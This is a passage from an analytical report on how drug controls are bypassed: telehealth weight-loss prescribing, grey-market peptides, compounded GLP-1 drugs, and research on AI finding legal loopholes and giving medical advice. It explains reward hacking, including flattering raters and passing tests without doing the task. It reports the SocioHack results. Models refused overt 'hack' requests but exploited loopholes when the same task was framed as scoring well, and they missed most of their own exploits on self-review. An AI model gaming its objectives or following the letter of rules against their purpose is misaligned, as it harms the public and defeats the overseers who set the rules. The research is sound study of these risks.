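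The simulated patient was a 28-year-old man with obesity, high blood pressure and prediabetes, who met the criteria for the drug, so a careful doctor might well have prescribed it too. The study shows how little the sites checked, but not how often they would prescribe to someone the drug might harm, such as a person with an eating disorder who enters a false weight. Only about a fifth of the sites required a full-body photograph. One site withdrew its prescription because the photograph did not match the weight the patient had reported.

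Nearly one in five adults taking a GLP-1 drug got the prescription online, according to epocrates' *GLP-1 telehealth sites prescribe fast, skip screening* (2026).

### Peptides for "research use only"

Grey-market peptide sellers sell without involving a prescriber. A buyer ticks a box to say that the product is for research, and the seller posts a vial of powder. Science News' *A shadowy market for weight-loss drugs has emerged online* puts the price of a vial of semaglutide or tirzepatide at about $100 and notes that buyers don't have to show that they are researchers. Partnership for Safe Medicines' *Judge blocks Colorado price cap on Enbrel* (2026) describes a 2026 test purchase by CBS in which the seller asked for no prescription, proof of age or medical history. The vial did not carry the research label shown on the website. CBS also spoke to the laboratory named on the seller's quality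 certificates and alleged that the certificates were false.

Nobody has a good count of peptide users. Peptide hashtags had drawn 230 million views on TikTok by May 2026, according to epocrates' *Illicit peptides slip through gaps in US drug policy* (2026), but views don't measure use. An analysis of millions of American health records found just over 1,000 people who had told a doctor since 2020 that they had used BPC-157, a peptide that sellers promote for healing injuries (Maxmen, *People Say These Peptides Hurt Them*, 2026). The real number is probably far higher, since patients have little reason to mention it. One Indiana seller had more than 54,000 customers, though not all of them bought peptides.

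Some of the supply comes through licensed businesses. A study of 378 people using retatrutide, an experimental weight-loss drug that no regulator has approved, found that 57% got it from online or telehealth vendors, 29% from compounding pharmacies and 9% from clinics (Partnership for Safe Medicines, *Study finds black market retatrutide is not as effective*, 2026). Federal law does not allow pharmacies to use retatrutide in compounding (FDA, 2026). One Florida pharmacy sent 153 retatrutide prescriptions into Ohio in a year and agreed to pay a $250,000 fine, according to Partnership for Safe Medicines' *Peptide therapies*.

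Laboratories often find that the vials do not match their labels. A Texas laboratory told The Guardian that about a third of the thousands of peptide products it tests fail, usually because they contain the wrong substance, the wrong amount or too many impurities. The failure rate had stayed about the same for 12 to 14 months, according to Partnership for Safe Medicines' *Over 200 patients bought unapproved imported peptides from a now-indicted Utah physician* (2026). In another analysis, 71% of grey-market samples that consumers sent to a testing facility did not meet the standard applied (Partnership for Safe Medicines' *Researchers find telehealth platforms prioritize “quick prescriptions over comprehensive care”* (2026)).

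A stricter pass mark could explain much of the gap between a third and 71%. Neither figure comes from a random sample. People who pay for a test may suspect a particular vial, which would make the market look worse than it is. They may also be careful buyers who choose better sellers, which would make it look better.

#### One seller's customers

Matthew Kawa, who owned the Indiana business Paradigm Peptides, sold peptides, hormones and muscle-building drugs called SARMs from 2019 to 2024. The website said the company was registered with the FDA and made and tested its products in its own American laboratories, but Kawa imported them from China, India and other countries and did not test them. Many of the products sold as SARMs contained testosterone, a controlled substance. Customers complained of heart problems, acne, suicidal thoughts and a lasting drop in natural testosterone, according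 to the US attorney's statement reproduced in Federighi's *Illinois Man and Indiana Woman Sentenced* (2026). Kawa also used forged laboratory certificates, according to Partnership for Safe Medicines' *Peptide vendor sentenced to six years for “incredible trail of harm”* (2026).

On July 30, 2026, a federal judge sentenced Kawa to five years and ten months in prison, and Kawa's sister, who worked for the business, to 16 months (Department of Justice's *United States v. Matthew Kawa*). The FDA had sent Kawa warning letters in 2020 and 2022, but he kept selling. He made about $5 million, or roughly $93 per customer. The court ordered about $78,000 in restitution for the victims investigators had identified, who must have been a small fraction of the people who bought mislabelled drugs.

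Other sellers have received shorter sentences. That same month a Michigan man got 21 months for his part in importing unapproved drugs, including peptides, from China (Department of Justice, 2026). A Massachusetts couple who made more than $600,000 by repackaging drugs from China each got a year and a day, according to the Department of Justice.

#### Mistakes and injuries

Even a pure peptide can injure someone who prepares it badly. C. Michael White, a pharmacist at the University of Connecticut, explains in Katie Couric Media's *DIY Peptide Injections Are Risky, Especially When Self-Administered* that sellers can't include instructions, because the FDA could use them as proof that the seller knew customers were injecting the product. Sellers therefore keep the protection of the research label partly by not telling buyers how to prepare the peptide.

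White and colleagues asked ten students aged 20 and ten adults in their 60s to dissolve a vial of powdered semaglutide, fill a syringe and inject a mannequin. Participants could first research the task on the internet or with AI and take notes. On average, both groups got fewer than half the steps right. Some picked a cloudy or expired liquid to dissolve the powder, many could not work out the dose, and many did not sterilise the vial or the skin. The younger group stayed fairly confident that they could do it correctly next time.

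With 20 people and one product, the study can't give a precise error rate. It also had no group without access to AI, so it can't show whether AI helped. But it shows that access to AI was not enough to make most of these people competent at a physical task they had never practised. That is one reason an FDA advisory panel thought patients would be safer getting six unapproved peptides from compounding pharmacies. In July 2026, the panel recommended letting those pharmacies make them.

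Users report a wide range of symptoms. Dylan Meetze told Maxmen that he felt as if he were underwater after three days of taking BPC-157 as a nasal spray, and that he had fatigue, anxiety and twitching muscles for months after he stopped. On Reddit, other users have blamed the drug for panic attacks, insomnia, blurred vision and burning skin. Some of these people may have had an unrelated illness or a contaminated vial. Many were already unwell or injured when they tried the drug, and nobody has run the clinical trials that would show how often people on a placebo develop the same symptoms.

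Official records of harm are thin. In the FDA's database, the Partnership for Safe Medicines found one life-threatening incident and one hospital admission that people had linked to suspected contamination of BPC-157. *Unregulated Peptide Use in the Age of Biohacking*, a 2026 review, warns that existing drug-safety monitoring may be poorly suited to detecting harm from these products. Drug companies have to investigate and pass on complaints about their medicines, but a seller who maintains that nobody injects the product is unlikely to report an illness that followed an injection.

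### Compounded weight-loss drugs

From 2022 to 2025, pharmacies could lawfully copy approved GLP-1 drugs because of shortages. The market shrank little when the shortages ended and the FDA resumed action against routine copies. *Study Finds Some Medical Spas Still Selling Compounded Weight-Loss Drugs* (Pieters, 2026) reports that University of Colorado researchers posed as customers and found 75 clinics and medical spas in Oklahoma and West Virginia that still offered compounded versions. Many of the products now contained an added ingredient such as vitamin B12, which lets a pharmacy present the drug as a personalised medicine rather than a copy. The lead researcher, Michael DiStefano, said there was no good evidence that many of these additions made the drugs safer or more effective. Four of the 23 pharmacies that supplied the clinics had no licence for sterile compounding. The researchers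 did not test the drugs, so they could not tell whether the unlicensed pharmacies' products were worse.

By July 2025 the FDA's database held 605 reports of adverse events involving compounded semaglutide and 545 involving compounded tirzepatide, according to Know Your Vial's *The Human Cost* (2026), an unofficial source. The same page cites a November 2024 claim by Novo Nordisk's chief executive that compounded semaglutide was linked to at least ten deaths, and compounded GLP-1 products to at least 100 hospital admissions. Novo Nordisk makes the approved version of semaglutide and loses sales to compounded versions.

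None of these reports proves that compounding caused the harm, since approved GLP-1 drugs also cause nausea and vomiting. Nobody knows how many people use the compounded versions, so the counts can't be turned into a rate. The counts may also be much too low, because ordinary compounding pharmacies do not have to report adverse events to the FDA. *Improving Medication Classification in GLP‐1RA Research* points out that studies based on health records and insurance claims also miss many users, since people often buy these drugs outside the normal health system.

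The evidence is clearer for overdoses. In 2024 the FDA warned that some patients had injected 5 to 20 times the intended dose because they confused the units on the label or syringe. This mistake happens because pharmacies supply the drug in vials, which require patients to measure each dose, whereas drug companies increasingly use pens designed to make injection simpler for untrained people.

### Why people buy

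Most people who treat themselves describe a medical need that their doctor or insurer did not meet. In the tramadol study, 95% of online buyers said they were treating pain. When Cicero and Ellis asked for the main reason for buying online, 55% of those who answered said they could not otherwise get the drug or enough of it, and 29% cited cost.

Van Nostrand, in *We're All One Crisis Away From Taking Unlicensed Research Peptides*, heard similar reasons in a few dozen interviews. Van Nostrand's doctor had agreed to prescribe tirzepatide, but the insurer refused to pay and the drug cost $1,500 a month. Friends were already using grey-market retatrutide. The interviewees knew they were taking a risk but thought doing nothing was riskier. They felt safe experimenting because they expected any problem to be obvious and reversible, and they mostly did not worry about harm very unlikely to happen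 or many years away.

Most of the interviewees came from Van Nostrand's own social network, and people whose experiments went badly may be less willing to talk. The interviewees' reasoning works reasonably well for a side effect such as nausea, which a user will notice and can stop, but it fails for a contaminated vial or a slow-growing tumour, which factory inspections and long trials exist to catch. Still, the interviews suggest that warnings alone won't deter many of these buyers, who have already considered the risk and see no better option.

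Many customers first bought unapproved GLP-1 drugs because of shortages, and they seem to have kept buying them because of the low price. The compounded versions in Chetty's study cost a median of about $230 a month, and grey-market versions cost even less. Overseas factories sell the raw drug cheaply enough for a small business to buy it, relabel it and post it at a profit. For peptides with no approved version, influencers create much of the demand. Meetze, for example, told Maxmen that he decided to take BPC-157 after hearing the podcaster and neuroscientist Andrew Huberman, who has more than 16 million followers online.

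Little of this bypass needed AI. Kawa started selling in 2019, three years before ChatGPT's release, and wrote a convincing website and deceived customers in 80 countries without a capable AI system. Online questionnaires were already replacing medical examinations in 2000. AI may have helped some newer sellers, but the grey market grew fastest while AI was improving and drug prices and fashions were also changing, so a rise in peptide sales or injury reports after 2025 would not show that AI was responsible. The GAO's test would allow a better comparison, because investigators could send ethics boards similar flawed studies prepared with and without AI help and see whether the careful boards still refused.

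## Experiments on whether AI finds loopholes in rules

A company that wants to avoid a drug rule without breaking it has to find a gap in the wording, which has usually meant paying specialist lawyers. Several research teams have tested whether language models can find such gaps. Most of the rules they used are from fields well outside medicine, and the closest detailed case concerns drug patents.

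*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether training a model to score well under a set of regulations leads it to the loopholes. The experiment grew out of a known problem in reinforcement learning, in which developers score a model's answers and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score only approximates what the developers want, and a model can learn to raise it in ways that defeat its purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model that people rate for helpfulness may learn to flatter them, and one that has to pass automated tests may learn to pass them without doing the task. Exploiting a legal loophole is similar, because it means following the wording of a law while defeating its purpose.

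### How SocioHack works

The team built SocioHack, a collection of 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two are based on real rules, in areas such as insider trading, bankruptcy and airline tickets, in which people had found loopholes that were later closed. The researchers removed the fixes and kept them as an answer key. Another 20 are invented institutions with planted loopholes. The last 20 move those institutions into fantasy settings, such as a magical academy, so that a model can't rely on what it has read about real ones.

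The experiment trained Qwen3-30B, a fairly small model that anyone can download. The model receives the rules, its role and how outcomes earn points, with no instruction to look for loopholes. Each round then has five steps.

1. The model writes six plans for getting a high score.
2. A second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, matches each plan to actions on a fixed list, works out the consequences and adds up the points. The model in training never sees the list or the formulas behind the consequences.
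3. Each plan earns a reward. A plan that breaks a rule added in an earlier round gets zero. Any other valid plan gets 1 if it beats the best score so far or 0.5 if it doesn't, plus up to 1 more for its rank among the round's plans.
4. Training makes plans with above-average rewards more likely.
5. Gemini writes a patch, a new rule that closes each loophole the model has just used, and adds it to the rules for the next round.

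A plan that sets a new record and ranks first scores 2, while one that repeats a closed loophole scores 0. Training therefore keeps steering the model towards loopholes that are still open. Ten rounds produce 60 plans for each rule system.

### What the model found

Liu and colleagues measured recall, the share of historical fixes whose loophole the model found, and precision, the share of its strategies that matched any of those fixes. They compared training with three methods that used the same number of plans but left the model unchanged.

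| Method | Recall, real rules | Precision, real rules | Recall, invented rules | Recall, fantasy versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for all 60 plans at once | 53.75% | 84.34% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Ask repeatedly, showing the patches | 42.81% | 79.32% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Combine and vary the best plans | 53.44% | 78.73% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

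The trained model did best on the real rules, but the untrained model recovered more than half of the historical fixes when asked for 60 plans, so most of the ability was there before training. Four other downloadable models trained the same way recovered between 46% and 52% of the fixes. One of them has only 4 billion parameters and can run on a good laptop.

Training had no clear advantage on the invented rules or their fantasy versions. Liu and colleagues explain that these systems concentrate on planted weaknesses, which a search soon exhausts, whereas real rules have several weaknesses that interact. Memory is another possible explanation. The historical loopholes were in news reports, forums and policy documents, which the model may have encountered, and training may partly have helped it recall them. Memory can't fully explain the results, because the untrained model did better on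 the fantasy versions than on the real rules. But another AI model wrote most of those planted loopholes from a list of ten familiar types, and human reviewers made sure they could be found.

### The drug-patent case

One of the real systems is the Hatch-Waxman Act, the American law on generic drugs. When a generic manufacturer challenges a patent, the brand-name company can sue, and the lawsuit usually delays FDA approval of the generic for up to 30 months. Companies found they could list more patents, sue again and get more delays. In 2003, Congress limited them to one delay per generic application. Some companies also paid generic manufacturers to settle patent cases and stay off the market for a time. The Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that such deals could violate competition law.

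SocioHack started from the rules as they stood before these reforms. The run's first patch stopped the repeated delays, as Congress had done, and the next ones limited payments for delay, as the Court had done. Later patches restricted product hopping, in which a company moves patients to a slightly different version of a drug before generics arrive, and capped the number of patent lawsuits per drug. Bills before Congress would do similar things, but none had become law.

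The match is striking, but it is one case, and the researchers call the order a tendency, not a guarantee. Gemini wrote the patches, and its training data very probably covered the 2003 law, the Supreme Court case and the long debate over product hopping. A fair test of foresight would use a rule whose loopholes nobody had yet described.

Exploiting patent rules also does a different kind of harm from evading safety rules. A company that exploits Hatch-Waxman keeps a cheaper copy of an approved drug off the market, so patients pay more and some go without, but nobody takes an untested drug as a result. The case shows that a model can get around a complicated pharmaceutical statute, but it is weaker evidence about rules like premarket approval, where a seller needs a way to avoid producing test data at all.

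### Penalties, refusals and self-criticism

The team also tried to stop the model from finding loopholes. They multiplied the penalties in the scoring by up to 20, raising the penalty for a suspended social media account, for instance, from 100 points to 2,000. The model took longer to find its first loophole, but its recall hardly changed. Several adjustments to the training method did little better. The most effective one reduced average recall on three of the real systems from 70% to 57%.

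This result doesn't show that fines are ineffective, even though a bigger penalty corresponds to a bigger fine in the economic model of bypass. A plan that stays within the wording of the rules may never trigger a penalty, however large. The AI model also had 60 attempts and lost only points when one failed, whereas a drug seller might get one attempt and lose a business or a medical licence if it failed.

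Refusals depended on how the researchers phrased the request. When they told the untrained model to hack the system and find a loophole, it often refused. When they asked for a high score under the same kind of rules, it almost never refused, even though the plans it wrote exploited loopholes. A consultant could ask for the fastest compliant route to market, which sounds equally innocent, and a safeguard that looks for harmful wording would not flag it. The experiment did not include the strongest commercial models, which may behave differently.

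The team then asked the model to review its own strategies, and it flagged only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative. It was fairly reliable when a plan used openly legal or ethical language, but it tended to miss plans that relied on an ambiguous procedure or on how two institutions' rules interact.

In longer runs of 100 rounds on five of the real systems, the model kept finding new loopholes as earlier ones were patched. The drug-patent run produced 64 loopholes and 58 patches. Scores in that run peaked at round 12, so the patches did make the loopholes less rewarding, but later plans often kept the same trick and changed the wording to comply with the latest patch.

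### How much the simulation can prove

SocioHack uses a language model, Gemini, both to score proposed loopholes and to decide whether they match historical fixes, whereas a real loophole has to hold up against officials, courts and competitors. In checks of both steps, human reviewers accepted 89.8% of a sample of Gemini's readings of the plans, and its matching decisions agreed with the final human judgment in 93 of 100 cases. But the two people who first labelled those cases agreed with each other on only 83, so what counts as the same loophole is partly a matter of opinion.

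Some of the matches are generous. One plan for buying cheap airline tickets matched nine of the ten amendments in its system. It includes a real trick, hidden-city ticketing, in which a traveller books a cheaper flight that stops at the place they want to go and leaves the airport there. But it also includes comparing prices with fuel surcharges added, which most people would call shopping around and the researchers treat as exploiting a gap in how surcharges are audited.

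The plans also tend to be vague. On a scale from 1 to 4, the trained model's strategies for the real rules averaged 2.6 for specificity. A 2 means the strategy names a relevant rule but not the exact gap, and a 3 means it identifies the gap. A lawyer working from one of these plans would often still have to do most of the work. The 61% is therefore best read as the share of known loopholes that the model could point towards, not the share that someone could use from its advice alone.

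### Two harder tests

Two other experiments required more exact answers, and the models did much worse. *Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) takes its title from computer security, where a zero-day is a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Sadler and Sherburn define a legal zero-day as a newly discovered flaw in the law that causes serious disruption immediately, without a lawsuit, and takes weeks or months to fix. Their main example is from Australia, where the constitution had barred dual citizens from Parliament since 1901. In 2017 several politicians turned out to hold a second citizenship, often without knowing it. The deputy prime minister lost his seat, and the crisis lasted about 18 months.

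To test whether AI could find flaws in laws, lawyers introduced flaws into existing laws by making small changes. In one puzzle, they altered some definitions so that the law no longer covered conduct it was supposed to prohibit. The new definitions still looked natural, even to lawyers with some knowledge of the area. Each model received the original and altered laws, without internet access, and had to find the flaw and explain why it mattered. Only one answer to each puzzle counted as correct.

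*Legal Zero-Days as a Novel Security Risk for AI Agents* (Diakopoulos, 2026) reports a test of six models from mid-2025 on only nine puzzles. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 10%, with a margin of error of 13.5 percentage points either way. Its true rate could therefore be close to zero or above 20%, and the ranking of the six models means little. Four puzzles were never solved, and detection rates for the other five ranged from 3% to 30%.

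Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme tested whether AI models could devise complete strategies for reducing American taxes (*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, 2025). They collected 36 known strategies, most from the tax authority's public list of abusive transactions. They gave two models from 2024 the relevant laws, a taxpayer's circumstances and the goal, and asked for a strategy. A tax expert gave the top grade only to strategies that worked legally and made commercial sense. OpenAI's o1-preview earned that grade for 11 of the 36, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for seven.

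One of o1-preview's tax strategies appeared to be new, and the researchers found no earlier description of it. A shared investment fund would buy a pair of opposite bets, one of which had to lose about as much as the other gained. The taxpayer would take most of the loss, and then other investors would put in more money so that most of the later gain went to them. *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2025) calls the strategy "probably a loser in court" and says that taxpayers would probably have to report it to the authorities.

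Newer models, from 2025, correctly filled in a missing step of a known strategy about half the time at best. The researchers also changed one step in each of the 36 strategies so that the strategy could not work, and asked the models whether it was at least arguable. The three reasoning models still judged between 12 and 20 of the broken strategies to be at least arguable. When they graded strategies that other models had written, their grades agreed only loosely with the expert's.

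A model can write 36 strategies in minutes, but somebody still has to work out which 11 are sound, and that checking is expensive. Each strategy in the collection took an expert at least nine hours to construct and check, and many American tax lawyers charge more than $1,000 an hour. A careful company would still pay for much of that checking, but a reckless one might skip it and might not need a strategy that would win in court. Blair-Stanek and colleagues explain that an arguable strategy can be enough to avoid penalties, and that many taxpayers who use one hope nobody audits them. Similarly, stem cell clinics stayed in business for years on a legal argument that they eventually lost.

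### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Models that looked for loopholes | What counted as success | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Small downloadable models | One of 60 plans matches a known fix | 61% of fixes matched |
| Sadler and Sherburn | Leading models of mid-2025 | The answer identifies one hidden flaw | 10% at best |
| Blair-Stanek and colleagues | Leading models of 2024 | An expert judges that the whole strategy works | 31% at best |

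SocioHack's score is higher than the legal puzzle score mainly because the tasks differ. The model that matched 61% of the historical fixes in SocioHack is weaker than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 10% on the puzzles. SocioHack allowed 60 attempts at rules with several known weaknesses and gave credit for a rough match, while each puzzle had one correct answer, which the lawyers had tried to hide. Someone looking for a way round a drug rule faces a task between these two. They can use any loophole and make unlimited attempts, but the loophole has to be real.

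All three experiments used models that are now old or small, and nobody appears to have rerun them on the strongest models of late 2026. The journal version of the legal puzzles paper, which Diakopoulos discussed in August, still reported no score above 10%. Diakopoulos expects models would do much better if they could search the internet for legal commentary.

Newer models do well at related work. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 77.64% on Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, which tests research into American corporate tax. On Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench*, the leading model scores about 55% under strict marking. Both benchmarks measure how well a model finds and applies the law, which a search for loopholes requires, but neither measures whether it can find loopholes.

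The closest thing to a late-2026 test is *Legal exploits may emerge at scale*, in which Ringe and Folkerts (2026) report using language models to find a substantial number of flaws in German law that, to their knowledge, nobody had recorded. The German constitution requires every government regulation to cite the statute that authorises it, and any provision that the cited statute doesn't cover is void. The models found regulations that seem to contain such provisions. For example, a rule that took effect in August 2026 makes certain documents about occupational diseases confidential, but the government may not have cited the law that would have allowed this.

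To find this kind of flaw, a model has to follow a reference from one law to another. The legal puzzles tested this skill, and the mid-2025 models mostly failed. The German examples suggest that models have improved, but they include only successful finds, so they don't show how many false alarms the models also produced. A court might also reject the argument. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *AIs Hacking the Law* (2026), described the work as "still in its early stages" but said that AI hacking of the law was coming. The legal scholar Scott Shapiro also takes the prospect seriously, in Lawfare's *Posting Through the Singularity* (2026).

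### Whether safety rules are exposed too

Schneier had made the wider argument in May 2026, in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, after Anthropic withheld a model because it was so good at finding flaws in software. Mozilla had used that model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. Schneier argues that a tax code, like software, is a set of instructions with inputs and outputs, and he expects models with the same skills to find many new tax loopholes. He is confident that the big investment banks are already looking for them in secret. He concedes that many of the models' ideas won't work, but says lawyers and accountants can pick out the good ones. He thinks the same could happen to "food and safety rules", or to any complex regulations that powerful people want to avoid.

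He worries most about the difference in how fast flaws get fixed. A software company can fix a flaw in days, but a country usually takes years to amend its tax code, and the people who profit from a loophole lobby to keep it. Drug law has also been slow to change, and Congress took four years to close the legal gap behind the 1982 opioid injuries.

The comparison with software is weak in one respect, because a computer carries out an instruction exactly as written, whereas a judge can ask what a law is for. Ringe and Folkerts accept that courts deal with most attempts to exploit the wording of a law. Legislators can make this easier by writing a broad standard instead of a precise rule. For example, a chemist can avoid a list of banned chemicals by changing a molecule, but a ban on anything substantially similar still applies after the change. Many countries have a similarly broad standard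 in tax law, which lets a court disregard an arrangement whose main purpose is to avoid tax.

Much of American drug law is already written broadly. Under the intended-use test, for instance, labeling a peptide for research use does little to protect its seller. Premarket approval covers every new drug, so a seller who wants to avoid it has to fit the product into an exemption, such as those for supplements, compounding or surgery. Because sellers can't rely on gaps in a list of banned products, they have fewer places to look for a loophole than they would in a tax code.

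But broad standards work only when somebody enforces them, and enforcement can be slow. The FDA needed six years to win its case against the California stem cell clinics, and similar clinics spread across the country in the meantime. If AI gives many more sellers a plausible legal argument, courts will have to hear each one, and the delays could grow. Honest companies also can't always tell in advance what a broad standard allows.

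Regulators can use the same models to look for gaps before others exploit them. Liu and colleagues suggest testing a rule in simulation before it takes effect and having human experts check what the model finds. Diakopoulos wants governments to scan existing laws as well. Blair-Stanek's team has given all 36 tax strategies to researchers at the American tax authority and published only five. In the long SocioHack runs, a narrow patch for each loophole often left the underlying trick available. For a drug regulator, that is a reason to rewrite a weak exemption around its purpose instead of adding another exception.

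### How many drug bypasses needed a loophole

Even a model excellent at finding loopholes would have been little use to most of the people who have bypassed drug controls. Ten of the best-known cases are laetrile, ephedra, the 1982 opioid, the New England Compounding Center, the stem cell clinics, Halford's herpes vaccine, He Jiankui's embryos, the AIDS buyers' clubs, the Compound Q trial and the home gene therapy kits. Only two clearly depended on a real gap in the wording of a law. The opioid was not on the list of banned drugs, and the stem cell clinics could arguably claim the exemption for same-day surgery.

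The buyers' clubs are a partial third case, because one group worked with lawyers to stretch a policy on personal imports to cover a supply network. Ephedra sellers used a freedom that Congress had deliberately given them. Laetrile's promoters and the gene therapy companies claimed to have found gaps, but their legal arguments were weak. The others relied on secrecy, false documents or open defiance.

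Neither of the two real gaps was hard to find, because the list of banned drugs was public and the surgery exemption was in the FDA's rules.

These ten cases probably understate the role of loopholes, because a company that quietly interprets the rules to avoid an expensive trial, and harms nobody visibly, is unlikely to become a case history. AI could also find loopholes that no lawyer has had a reason to look for.

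A single loophole can also spread widely, because other sellers can copy it with little effort. Many of the compounded weight-loss drugs still on sale rely on the same argument, that an added vitamin makes them personalised, and most of the pharmacies probably didn't have to work it out themselves.

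## Experiments on whether AI replaces experts or fabricates evidence

Most of those ten cases required something other than a loophole, such as a better chemist for the seller of the 1982 opioid or an ethics certificate for He Jiankui. Researchers have tested whether AI can supply expertise to people who lack it, and whether it can produce false evidence good enough to deceive a gatekeeper. A model's own score on such a test can be much higher than its uplift, which is how much better a person performs with AI than without it.

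### Chatbots in the hands of the public

People who treat themselves without seeing a doctor have to work out what is wrong and how urgent it is. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether a language model helps them do this. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

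The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two scenarios. They randomly assigned some participants to use one of three models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) and told the rest to use whatever they normally would at home. Most of that control group typed the symptoms into Google or another search engine, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

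When researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right response 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right response about as often as the people using the models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

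Users never received much of the medical information that the models could have given them. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, and when they didn't, it was often because the user had left something out. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and just seven of those users added more symptoms later. Users also had trouble recognising correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only about a third of them correct, and users' final lists were hardly more accurate. The models could also give inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

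The participants were paid £2.25 to act out an imaginary illness. A real patient can notice new symptoms and has more reason to keep asking questions. The trial also measured diagnosis and urgency, whereas many people who bypass a doctor already have a diagnosis and a particular drug in mind, and mainly need someone to check whether that drug is safe for them.

### Newer models and trained users

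All three models date from 2024. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, later tested models including GPT-5, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Grok 4 on 29 cases based on a medical reference book (The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope in study*). With complete information, every model reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. But they failed to produce an appropriate list of conditions to consider more than 80% of the time. The lead researcher said the models struggle "at the open-ended start of a case", which is when a patient is most likely to consult one.

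*MedRoundsQA* (2026) made models gather information by questioning a simulated patient for up to 20 turns. On 60 difficult cases, the models reached the right diagnosis 27% of the time, while resident doctors using the same interface did so 48% of the time and asked fewer questions. *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage* tested both models on real cases of back pain and found that they generally did better with answers to a structured questionnaire than with the patient's main complaint alone. A developer could therefore close some of the gap by having the chatbot ask the right questions instead of waiting for the user to volunteer the answers.

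None of these three tests included members of the public, and simulated patients are a poor substitute. When Bean and colleagues replaced their human participants with AI simulations, the simulations named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. The simulated scores also did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard.

Few trials give newer models to the public. The largest may be Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, which enrolled 6,360 people to compare a language model with ordinary internet search. It finished in July 2025, but its results do not appear to be public.

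People with medical training have gained more from AI. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a randomised trial of 68 students. Those with AI chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it. On one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with AI were right and none of the others were. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with AI help and 65% without.

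The students and doctors worked on different cases from the public, so the trials can't show how much of the difference is due to training. But trained people are more likely to know which symptoms matter and to notice a bad suggestion. If that explains the difference, AI will for now help a clinic with inexperienced staff more than it helps a patient alone at home. The clinic would still need a licensed prescriber to sign.

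### Advice about drugs

When someone has already chosen a drug, a doctor helps most by spotting reasons not to take it. *MedPI* (2026) tested models in simulated conversations with patients and found that most had serious weaknesses in medication safety and in recognising when a treatment was unsuitable. GPT-5 did comparatively well on core medical skills but fell far short of what safe use would require.

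In other evaluations, people graded chatbots' written answers. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* found that 28 of 300 answers about nerve pain caused by diabetes (9.3%) were unsafe or potentially unsafe, six of them seriously so. The rate ranged from 5% for ChatGPT to 15% for Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, but there were so few unsafe answers that the difference could be due to chance. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) reports a broader test of five chatbots in which a fifth of the answers were "highly problematic". The two tests used different questions and standards, so their results don't show that chatbots are safer on nerve pain than on other subjects.

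Advertising can also change what a model recommends, an influence that a good prescriber is supposed to protect patients from. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a test of 12 models on 33 cases written by doctors. Adding a clearly labelled advertisement for a drug raised the share of answers that chose that drug from 35% to 47.6%.

Nobody appears to have published a similar evaluation of chatbot answers about unapproved drugs, such as grey-market peptides. Those answers could well be worse, because models have few clinical trials and a lot of sellers' advertising to draw on. Chatbots may also refuse such questions more often, which would protect some users but lead others to ask on Reddit instead.

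Bad advice from a chatbot does harm only if someone acts on it. Some people have injured themselves after following such advice. However, *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that research on whether people follow chatbots' advice relies largely on what they say they would do. In those studies, people said they were less likely to follow advice from a chatbot than from a doctor.

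### Models with instructions not to act as doctors

The FDA regulates medical devices, which can include software that diagnoses or treats disease. Most chatbots fall outside those rules because their makers state that the chatbots are not for medical advice. The legal status of peptides sold with a research label similarly depends on which use the maker disclaims.

Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether instructions could keep a model within the role its disclaimers describe. They told GPT-4 and Llama 3 to act as a tool that supports doctors but lacks FDA authorisation. They also told the models to give general information and avoid specific diagnoses or treatment orders, especially in an emergency. The researchers asked first about preventive care and then about an emergency, such as a cardiac arrest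 or an opioid overdose, and repeated each set of requests five times.

Both models followed the rules in their final answers about preventive care. In the emergency scenarios, GPT-4 gave a specific diagnosis or treatment every time, and Llama 3 did so 52% of the time. A longer prompt with 48 examples from FDA guidance did not reduce the overall rate. The researchers had also prepared a plea from a desperate trainee doctor to get around the instructions, but in most cases they didn't need it.

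The paper describes all the advice as clinically appropriate. That seems too favorable, since its examples include Llama 3 recommending aspirin for an opioid overdose. Some other advice, such as giving antibiotics through a vein, was suitable only for a trained clinician.

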